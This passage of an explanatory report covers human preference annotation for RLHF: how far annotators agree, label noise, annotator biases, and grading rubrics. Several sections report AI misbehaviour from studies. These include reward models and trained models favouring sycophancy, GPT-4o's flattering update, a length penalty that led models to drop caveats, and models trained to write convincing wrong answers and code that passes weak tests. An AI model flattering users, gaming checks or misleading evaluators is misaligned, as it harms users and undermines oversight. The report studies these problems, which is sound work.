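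Much of the variation in agreement in the summarisation project is explained by how difficult the comparisons were. Its researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model, and about 80% when comparing a model's summary with a person's. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their disagreements may therefore have been oversights that a colleague could point out, although some researchers may have given way without being persuaded.

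Screening the InstructGPT annotators did not obviously make them agree more. Ouyang and colleagues found that a separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other more often than the screened group did. The two groups may have judged different material, so the comparison does not show that screening reduced agreement.

### How filtering raises the figure

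Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure for HelpSteer3-Preference, a weighted kappa of 0.890. (The weighting treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one.) But they calculated it after filtering out the outlying scores and the most divided pairs. The earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* used nearly the same procedure and gives the figure at each step:

| Scores included | Weighted kappa |
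|---|---|
| All scores | 0.489 |
| The three closest per pair, without pairs where these differ by more than 2 | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to a tie | 0.878 |

The annotators did not change their minds between the first row and the last. NVIDIA removed the scores that disagreed.

When five people judge a pair, this filter cannot reject it. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so at least three of the five must favour the same answer, and scores on the same side never differ by more than 2. If five people scored every pair at random, all the pairs would pass, and the three closest scores for each would give a weighted kappa of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, depending on whether the calculation counts −1 and 1 as one step apart or two. NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not scoring at random, since their unfiltered agreement was well above zero, and the filter can reject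 pairs with only three or four scores. Still, 0.890 is weak evidence of how often two annotators would independently agree.

Agreement figures are more informative before filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected scores for single answers. Agreement on helpfulness (weighted kappa) was initially 0.465, and NVIDIA and its vendor eventually excluded about half of all annotations. Zhang and colleagues later restored the excluded scores, converted them into preferences and found agreement of 0.389. Their figure was 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each.

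A fairer check of a combined label compares it with the votes of annotators who did not help form it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) did this for HelpSteer3. Pairs with stronger evidence for the label also had higher agreement among these other annotators, but only by 3.65 percentage points. When the researchers reused the votes behind the label, agreement was 100% at every strength except a tie, so that comparison did not test the label.

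### What 73% agreement implies

If each answer wins about half the time, 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46.

The same figure also gives an estimate of accuracy, under two assumptions: every pair has one truly better answer, and annotators make their mistakes independently. Let p be the probability that an annotator picks the better answer. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

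p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p ≈ 0.84. In 100 pairs, both annotators would be right about 70 times and both wrong about 3 times. In the other 27, exactly one of them would be wrong.

Stiennon and colleagues published a result that can test this model. Their annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 83%. A majority vote among three such people would be right about 92% of the time. To check their votes, the team compared them with the choices of researchers, who also make mistakes. Single annotators matched the researchers 72% of the time as well, so the model puts the researchers' accuracy at 83% too. The majority and a researcher should then agree this often:

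0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78

The measured figure was 77%, so the model fits well. That fit is not enough to conclude that annotators are right 83% of the time or that more votes would remove most of their mistakes.

But a model in which no annotator is wrong fits equally well. Neither answer might be truly better, with 83% of people preferring one answer in every pair and 17% the other. If "is right" is replaced with "shares the majority's taste", the calculation stays the same, including the 78%. More votes would then measure the majority's taste more precisely but would not correct any mistakes.

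Extra votes do help to rule out some explanations. If everyone agreed on 44% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest, two annotators would again agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would match a researcher no more often than one annotator does. The rise to 77% is evidence against disagreement being spread across pairs in this extreme way, but it doesn't show why annotators disagree.

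### Asking the same person again

Showing people the same pair of answers twice can help separate inconsistency from differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer with access to personal details about the participant and the other without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

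When participants judged the same pairs of answers a second time, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Differences between people cannot explain these changes, because each participant's choices were compared with their own earlier ones. The participants were also the users, so nobody had to guess what the user wanted.

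Some of the 24 changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Even so, the result suggests that some disagreement between annotators comes from close calls, on which the same person might choose differently on another day, rather than from factual mistakes or lasting differences in taste.

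Neither agreement between annotators nor repeating a judgement proves it right. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a language model repeated its own judgements of research papers more reliably than people repeated theirs, but the researchers warn against reading this as greater accuracy.

### The item, the annotator or the task

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement under the data, the task and the annotator. An item may be ambiguous, the question or screen layout may be confusing, and annotators may have different backgrounds or make mistakes. These causes can combine, as when people from different groups understand an ambiguous sentence differently. A model can learn variation that follows a pattern, such as one group's consistent preference, but it can't learn random slips.

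Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to find out which cause of disagreement matters most. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers in two formats, one where they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and one where they chose the better answer or neither. Two students judged each pair, and both used the two formats at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

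Overall agreement was similar, at 54% for preferences calculated from the ratings and 59% for direct choices. But the pairs that divided people sharply were mostly different in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of pairs was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Students' own preferences also matched across formats only 60% of the time, although most mismatches involved a tie and only 12% of all cases were reversals.

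Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends more on how the task is designed. The low overlap is evidence against blaming the items. However, nobody judged the same pairs twice in the same format, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. If people change about a third of their choices when they repeat the same task later, many pairs will look ambiguous on one occasion but not another.

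Other evidence suggests that direct comparison has some advantage over ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the aesthetic quality of images. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for comparisons calculated from ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had received the same helpfulness score. A five-point scale can hide differences that people notice when they see the answers side by side.

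Zhang and colleagues instead read pairs on which annotators had disagreed and looked for the reasons. By their definition, which left out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These were the main reasons, and a pair could have more than one:

| Reason | Example of the difference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
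| Length | 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | A wrong claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | Two recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |

For the PostgreSQL request, one answer described the database software's strengths, while the other imitated the software by displaying a command prompt. Each answer fits a reasonable reading of what the user wanted. Annotators also disagreed about when a model should refuse a request and how it should word the refusal.

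Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports this only in part. The row for mistakes covers errors in the answers, which one annotator may overlook or consider less serious. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, and the answers can't show that this happened. Almost any two answers also differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to length afterwards. The researchers' classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

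The evidence as a whole suggests that taste and unclear requests cause a large share of disagreements, and that inconsistency causes another large share. No study has reliably measured the proportions.

### Three roles for annotators

A developer can decide how to treat disagreement without knowing the cause of every case, but needs to know what the judgements are for. The philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

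| Role | Whom to select | How to check the work | How to combine the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who choose as the designers would | The designers' gold labels, or agreement between annotators | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | A majority vote is usually enough |
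| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share of votes for each answer |
| Hold authority | A random, representative group | Neither gold labels nor agreement | By a fair rule, perhaps majority vote |

Whether a dissenting annotator is wrong depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement, anyone who chooses differently from the designers has made a mistake, even on a matter of taste. If they give evidence about facts, the facts determine who is wrong. If they give evidence about a community's views, someone in the minority has made no mistake, because leaving out that vote would make the community look more united than it is. If the group has the authority to decide which answer is better, the minority has simply been outvoted.

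InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues selected annotators partly for agreeing with them and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Coyne classifies early work at Anthropic as evidence. Researchers there mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. "Jury learning", a research method, is an example of authority. It models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups should decide, and in what proportions.

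Mixing the roles causes problems. A company that wants to know what the public finds offensive defeats its own purpose if it removes annotators who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. If annotators are told only to check that an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may judge by company policy, another by a personal standard and a third by what most people would say. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement. A company could also present its own choices as the verdict of independent annotators, and so appear less responsible for the results.

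Coyne argues that paid annotators can have authority over the company that wrote their instructions, because organisations can bind themselves to other people's decisions, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But this requires a representative group of annotators and a company that accepts their decisions even when it disagrees. Ordinary contract annotation rarely meets either condition.

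Coyne advises against using one process to judge every quality of an answer. Experts should judge whether a drug dose is correct, while a chatbot's designers should largely decide whether it sounds excited. Judging whether it is acceptable to quote an offensive lyric requires evidence about the community's standards, and a political controversy may require a representative group with authority. In the wine-stain example, an expert could judge the use of bleach and the developer could decide how long an answer should be. Somebody would still have to decide how much each judgement counts, which Coyne leaves open.

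### Should the data keep the disagreement?

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They want developers to publish each annotator's choices, as NVIDIA now does for HelpSteer2, rather than a single combined label. They also distinguish disagreement from ties. If four people all find two answers equally good, they agree with each other, but if two strongly prefer one answer and two strongly prefer the other, they disagree, even though the average may also be zero.

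There is also a practical reason to discard less data. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Comparisons that annotators felt unsure about were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement did not help.

Even when annotators disagree, a chatbot cannot both refuse a request and fulfil it, so someone has to choose, and a majority vote is a simple method. Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise set one policy and record who disagreed and why.

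When annotators disagree about which answer is better, the product often doesn't have to treat all users alike. A chatbot can ask what an unclear request means, or let users choose between short and long answers. Developers can design for these differences only if the data show where people disagree.

Even when every annotator's vote is kept, the trained model may not reflect how the votes split. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly scores the short answer 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In reinforcement learning with a penalty weight β of 0.1, the ideal model's odds of writing the short answer rise by a factor of e^(0.41/0.1), or about 60. A model that initially wrote short answers half the time would end up writing them about 98% of the time.

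Reward models may not reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained some on majority labels and others on every individual vote. With both kinds, the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. The team then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These were better at identifying the pairs of answers on which annotators had disagreed, improving by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find the questions that need a deliberate policy or a user setting.

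Keeping every vote means keeping the careless ones too, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these are still difficult to separate from real disagreements. Annotators' written reasons help, but do not fully settle which votes were careless.

### Recording differences between populations

Most preference datasets have too few votes per pair to show how a population is divided. If 60% of people prefer one answer, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making the pair look settled.

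The choice of annotators matters as much as their number. Coyne distinguishes a diverse group, which includes many kinds of people, from a representative one, which includes them in roughly the same proportions as the population. A diverse group is more useful for discovering harms that only some people would recognise, but a representative one is needed to estimate what the public thinks. Datasets labelled by either kind of group are rare, partly because they are expensive.

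For DICES, a dataset published in 2023, researchers recruited a wide range of people to judge the safety of chatbot conversations, so that others could study how the ratings vary between demographic groups. PRISM (2024) collects individualised feedback and aims for representative participation, and PERSONA (2025) is a testbed for models that should serve people with different values.

Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from opinion surveys. A team would define the population it wants to represent, set quotas for groups within it and record relevant details about each annotator. It could then weight the votes to correct imbalances. If people over 60 make up 20% of the population but only 5% of the annotators, each vote from that group would be counted four times. Weighting cannot supply views that nobody in the sample holds, and it makes the result depend heavily on a few people.

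Comparing two groups' preferences on a single pair of answers takes far more votes than choosing a winner. If 70% of one group and 50% of another prefer the same answer, a study needs about 90 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ordinary preference data, with three to five votes per pair, can reveal such differences only across many pairs, and only if the dataset records who cast each vote.

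## What do annotators' errors and biases do to the trained model?

Random errors in annotators' labels weaken what a model learns, but more data can largely make up for them. An error that many annotators share does more harm because the model learns it as if it were part of the task. More labels from the same annotators only strengthen the error, and reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference they share into a strong tendency in the model.

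### The same error rate with different results

Suppose two teams each judge 1,000 pairs of answers. The better answer is the longer one in 500 pairs and the shorter one in the other 500. Each team chooses the wrong answer in 200 pairs. The first team's errors are random. The second team's annotators like long answers, so they make most of their errors when the better answer is the shorter one.

| | Random slips | Preference for length |
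|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the better answer is longer | 400 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Correct choices when the better answer is shorter | 400 of 500 | 325 of 500 |
| Correct choices in total | 800 | 800 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 500 | 650 |
| Points the reward model learns to give for quality | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Points it learns to give for length | 0 | 1.16 |

The last two rows give the scores that best fit each team's choices under the Bradley-Terry model, one for quality and one for length. The second reward model gives the longer answer 1.16 extra points, so when two answers are equally good, it predicts that annotators will choose the longer one 76% of the time.

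In a real sample, the first team's slips might slightly favour long answers by chance. With 100,000 pairs, this chance effect would almost disappear, but the effect of the second team's preference would still be 1.16 points.

Extra votes help only with the first kind of error. They do not correct a mistake that most annotators share, as with the sidewinder in ImageNet. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that annotators who share working conditions may also share the bias those conditions produce, and that quality checks based on agreement will not remove it.

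Random errors still have a cost, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, express as a formula. If annotators would prefer an answer with probability p, and a share η of the labels flips at random, the probability in the data becomes:

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

With p at 0.95 and η at 0.2, this is 0.77. The score difference between the two answers shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21, but the better answer keeps the higher score as long as η is below 0.5. The researchers also propose a corrected loss under which surprising labels, which normally change the model most and are often wrong, have little effect. The loss assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, so it is not designed to remove a preference for length.

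### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Image classifiers can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), researchers trained models on a mix of correctly and randomly labelled images. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a model still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits in MNIST. With five random labels per correct one, a model trained on ImageNet had the right class among its top five guesses over 70% of the time.

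A model can learn from mostly wrong labels if the errors are spread over many classes. Suppose images of digits each have one correct label and 100 random ones. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, each digit gets about ten, and the correct label brings the right digit to about 11. With enough images, a model can detect that small lead. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the error rate at which a model can no longer pick out the right class at (c − 1)/c for evenly spread errors, where c is the number of classes. That is 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but 50% for a choice between two answers.

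Reward models may be less robust to wrong labels than they first appear. For *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. However, guessing gets half of all pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of that, and a model that keeps 79% is right only 55% of the time.

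*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that a model's accuracy on comparisons published by Anthropic fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. The model kept 87% of its original accuracy but lost more than 60% of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing.

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. The models often still ranked the better answer first, but by a smaller margin. Reinforcement learning uses the size of that margin, so a reward model can rank answers accurately and still give weaker guidance.

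Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how labelling errors affect a language model trained with DPO. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, changed some of them, and trained a smaller model with 770 million parameters on the result. The large reward model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

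When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%. Errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much damage as completely random ones. Keeping the model closer to its starting point did not help, but discarding low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error.

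The effect of labelling errors also depends on the data. Im and Li (2025) proved in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, under simplifying assumptions, that randomly flipped preference labels do little harm if there are enough examples and the preferred and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. Training needs far more examples when the answers are hard to tell apart or the error rate is high.

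Preference training therefore seems more fragile than image classification at the same rate of random errors. These experiments used different models and measures, so they cannot show how much more fragile it is. The main reason is probably the number of possible labels. Random errors in image labels can be spread across 999 wrong classes, while an error in a comparison always favours the worse response.

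Preference data also starts out with more errors. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences differ from the correct ones, though some of those differences may be matters of taste. If 25% of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate to 35%, because some flips correct existing errors. That is close to the range where performance falls steeply.

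### Length, format and agreement with the user

None of these experiments tested a consistent bias, and annotators have several. The best documented is a preference for longer answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that trained a reward model on Stack Exchange upvotes. A language model trained with that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

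A correlation between score and length is weaker evidence of bias, since a longer answer may be better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of 0.32 across five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of test prompts for chatbots. A published correction reduced it to 0.04, but this overall figure hid an overcorrection. When they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers, and in three of those the preference was stronger than the model's original length preference in either direction.

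The evidence on formatting is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that format was a common reason for the disagreements they classified. This suggests that annotators react to lists and headings, but the finding doesn't show whether they favour them on average.

Reward models can score agreement with the user above a correct answer. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree or flatter "sycophancy". Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

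*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one in 12% to 87% of cases when the user suggested it, depending on the model and the test. Newer and larger models generally did better, but even one of the better ones switched on 51% of a set of school mathematics questions.

These measurements are of reward models, which may have picked up the bias from AI-made labels as well as from people. Still, Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human comparisons in which annotators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even when the researchers controlled for truthfulness. An annotator may find such an answer more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

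### How optimisation enlarges a bias

A small bias in the reward model can become a large one in the language model, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest. If 55 of 100 annotators choose the answer that agrees with the user over one that is otherwise equally good, the reward model gives agreement about 0.2 extra points. Reinforcement learning then enlarges this bias, as it did the 60–40 split over short answers. With the same penalty weight of 0.1, a model that used to agree with users' mistakes 10% of the time would do so 45% of the time.

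The search can also go beyond anything annotators saw. They may have compared answers of 100 and 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. If the reward model learned that longer is better, it may give an answer of 1,000 words an even higher score, although no annotator has approved one that long. If the language model then happens to produce such an answer during training, the high score will reinforce it.

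Without any further training, Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. On prompts where answers that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average score, the chosen answer agreed with the mistake more often when there were more candidates. On the other prompts, it agreed less often. Optimisation therefore strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had, including a tendency to favour correcting mistakes.

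A developer can subtract points for a known bias, but the model may then exploit another one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and a public reward model, adding a penalty for long answers. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
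| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty had not affected confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers explain that caveats make an answer longer and that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, so leaving out caveats both avoids the penalty and raises the score. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked.

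Flattery might increase in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined eight models' replies to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies siding with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. But in the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without strengthening others.

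### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the user ratings probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in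 GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably shared a bias with the training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions.

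By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added flattery tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when user tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

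Chatbots still flatter users. In a 2026 analysis quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found flattery in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Work that annotators cannot judge

Mistakes that annotators lack the time or skill to find are harder to correct than flattery, which users can recognise once they look for it. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long, presumably because these features are easier to judge than the facts.

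To see whether training exploits this, Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a text. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in that time. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks. For the question-answering task, they trained the model with two reward models, one specific to the task and one built on general chatbot preferences.

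| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Change in approval of all answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, its reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests people tended to write. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the students' tests, and its code was harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

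*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises serious doubts about what caused this. They examined the original study's code and found that it cut the long texts to a small fraction of their length during training. In about 87% of cases, the model being trained saw too little of the text to answer the question. The reward model saw none of it. Because neither model could tell which answer was right, training could reward little except persuasiveness.

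They then repeated the question task with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with staying near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy barely rose above guessing, so the full text accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human judgements or the other two experiments. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

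The original result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, and better evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the reward cannot check the answer. Here, the answer could not be checked because of a mistake that developers would normally avoid, but annotators can face the same problem when a proof or a large program is too difficult to follow.

### Helping annotators to check

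The replication suggests one remedy, giving the judge the material needed to check the answer. NVIDIA let annotators use a search engine and required them to have a relevant degree. Both are sensible precautions, but NVIDIA's results do not show how much either improved the labels or the trained models.

The evidence for checking correctness separately is clearer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of answers that a reward model favoured, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is only possible when someone already knows the answer or a program can test it. The check also has to be thorough, as the two simple programming tests showed.

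Another approach is to have a model point out possible flaws for the annotator to verify. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Annotators found about 50% more flaws when they had these critiques. The critiques also helped them find the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

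Annotators who find more flaws do not necessarily give better preference labels, and the experiment did not train a new model on the assisted judgements. Annotators might also accept a mistaken critique too readily, as some did with suggested classes for photographs. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them, so a model may detect a bad answer without explaining what is wrong with it.

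## How are grading checklists and agent runs annotated?

A model's critique can help an annotator find the flaws in one answer, whereas a rubric lists in advance the criteria for judging any answer to a task. An expert writes the rubric once, and a model can then apply it to thousands of answers. AI agents carry out tasks by using software, so an annotator reviewing an agent's run has to judge what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

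### Why developers want more than a preference

A program can test whether code works, but not whether a letter to an insurer is persuasive or medical advice suits the patient. Annotators can compare answers to such tasks, but their choice doesn't show why they preferred one. With a grading checklist, or rubric, developers can trace a low score to the criteria the answer failed.

A rubric also gives a model more to learn from than a pass-or-fail grade. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model that succeeds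 10% of the time and writes eight answers will fail on all eight 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A rubric can still score a near miss above a useless answer, which lets the model learn from the prompt even when every answer fails.

They tested the idea on a small model that rewrites questions as search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, the scores differed within only 6.5% of the groups. With a reward that combined a rubric and a graded measure of the search results, the scores differed within 44% of the groups, and the search results improved by up to 6%. Since both parts of the reward were graded, the rubric probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

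### How an expert writes a rubric

Projects differ in the details, but the work usually follows these steps:

1. The expert writes a realistic task, with any documents it requires.
2. The expert lists what a good answer must do, as questions with a yes-or-no answer.
3. Each criterion gets a weight. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones.
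4. The expert or a colleague grades sample answers of varying quality. A criterion that every answer meets does not help to tell good answers from bad ones, and one that weak answers meet more often than strong ones is probably wrong.
5. The expert rewords, splits or removes the criteria that caused trouble, and tests the rubric again.

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine experts write rubrics of 2 to 10 criteria for 1,147 tasks. The experts saw the tasks but not the answers, so that they would not write criteria to fit an answer they already liked. Two experts drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria on which they agreed. The team then tried some of the rubrics on further answers.

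Each criterion should test one thing and make sense without the others, because the grading model in Rubricon receives only the answer and one criterion, without the original task. It can therefore grade "says that the final took place on 14 July 2024" but not "gives the correct date".

Experts can't always list their criteria, because some are habits they have never put into words. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) start from reviewers' margin comments on documents. A model drafts a rubric from these comments, uses it to predict what the reviewer would write about other passages, and revises it where the predictions are wrong. Across nine kinds of documents, the predicted comments scored 4.93 out of 10 for matching the original comments, compared with 2.90 without a rubric. But models had generated the documents for seven of the nine, and the comments on them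 came from existing rubrics. On the two sets with real reviewers' comments, scores rose less, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays.

Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades. The explanations covered four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and numbers in the question, and these became the rubric. The team checked the grading model's scores against the experts' before using the model's scores for training. The experts had no more work to do after that, however many answers the model graded.

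### Scoring an answer

Here is a possible rubric for the question about red wine on a wool jumper. Answer A recommends blotting, cold water and wool detergent, and answer B recommends a hot wash with bleach. Answer C gives all the right advice, then suggests bleach for any stain that remains.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to use cold water | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
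| Tells the user to blot the stain | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends a detergent suitable for wool | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells the user to dry the jumper flat | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends bleach | −5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | 11/12 = 0.92 | −4/12 = −0.33 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

A model answers each question with yes or no. For the last criterion, "yes" means that the answer being graded contains the fault. Software adds the weights of the criteria marked "yes" and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, here 12. The result is the reward in reinforcement learning.

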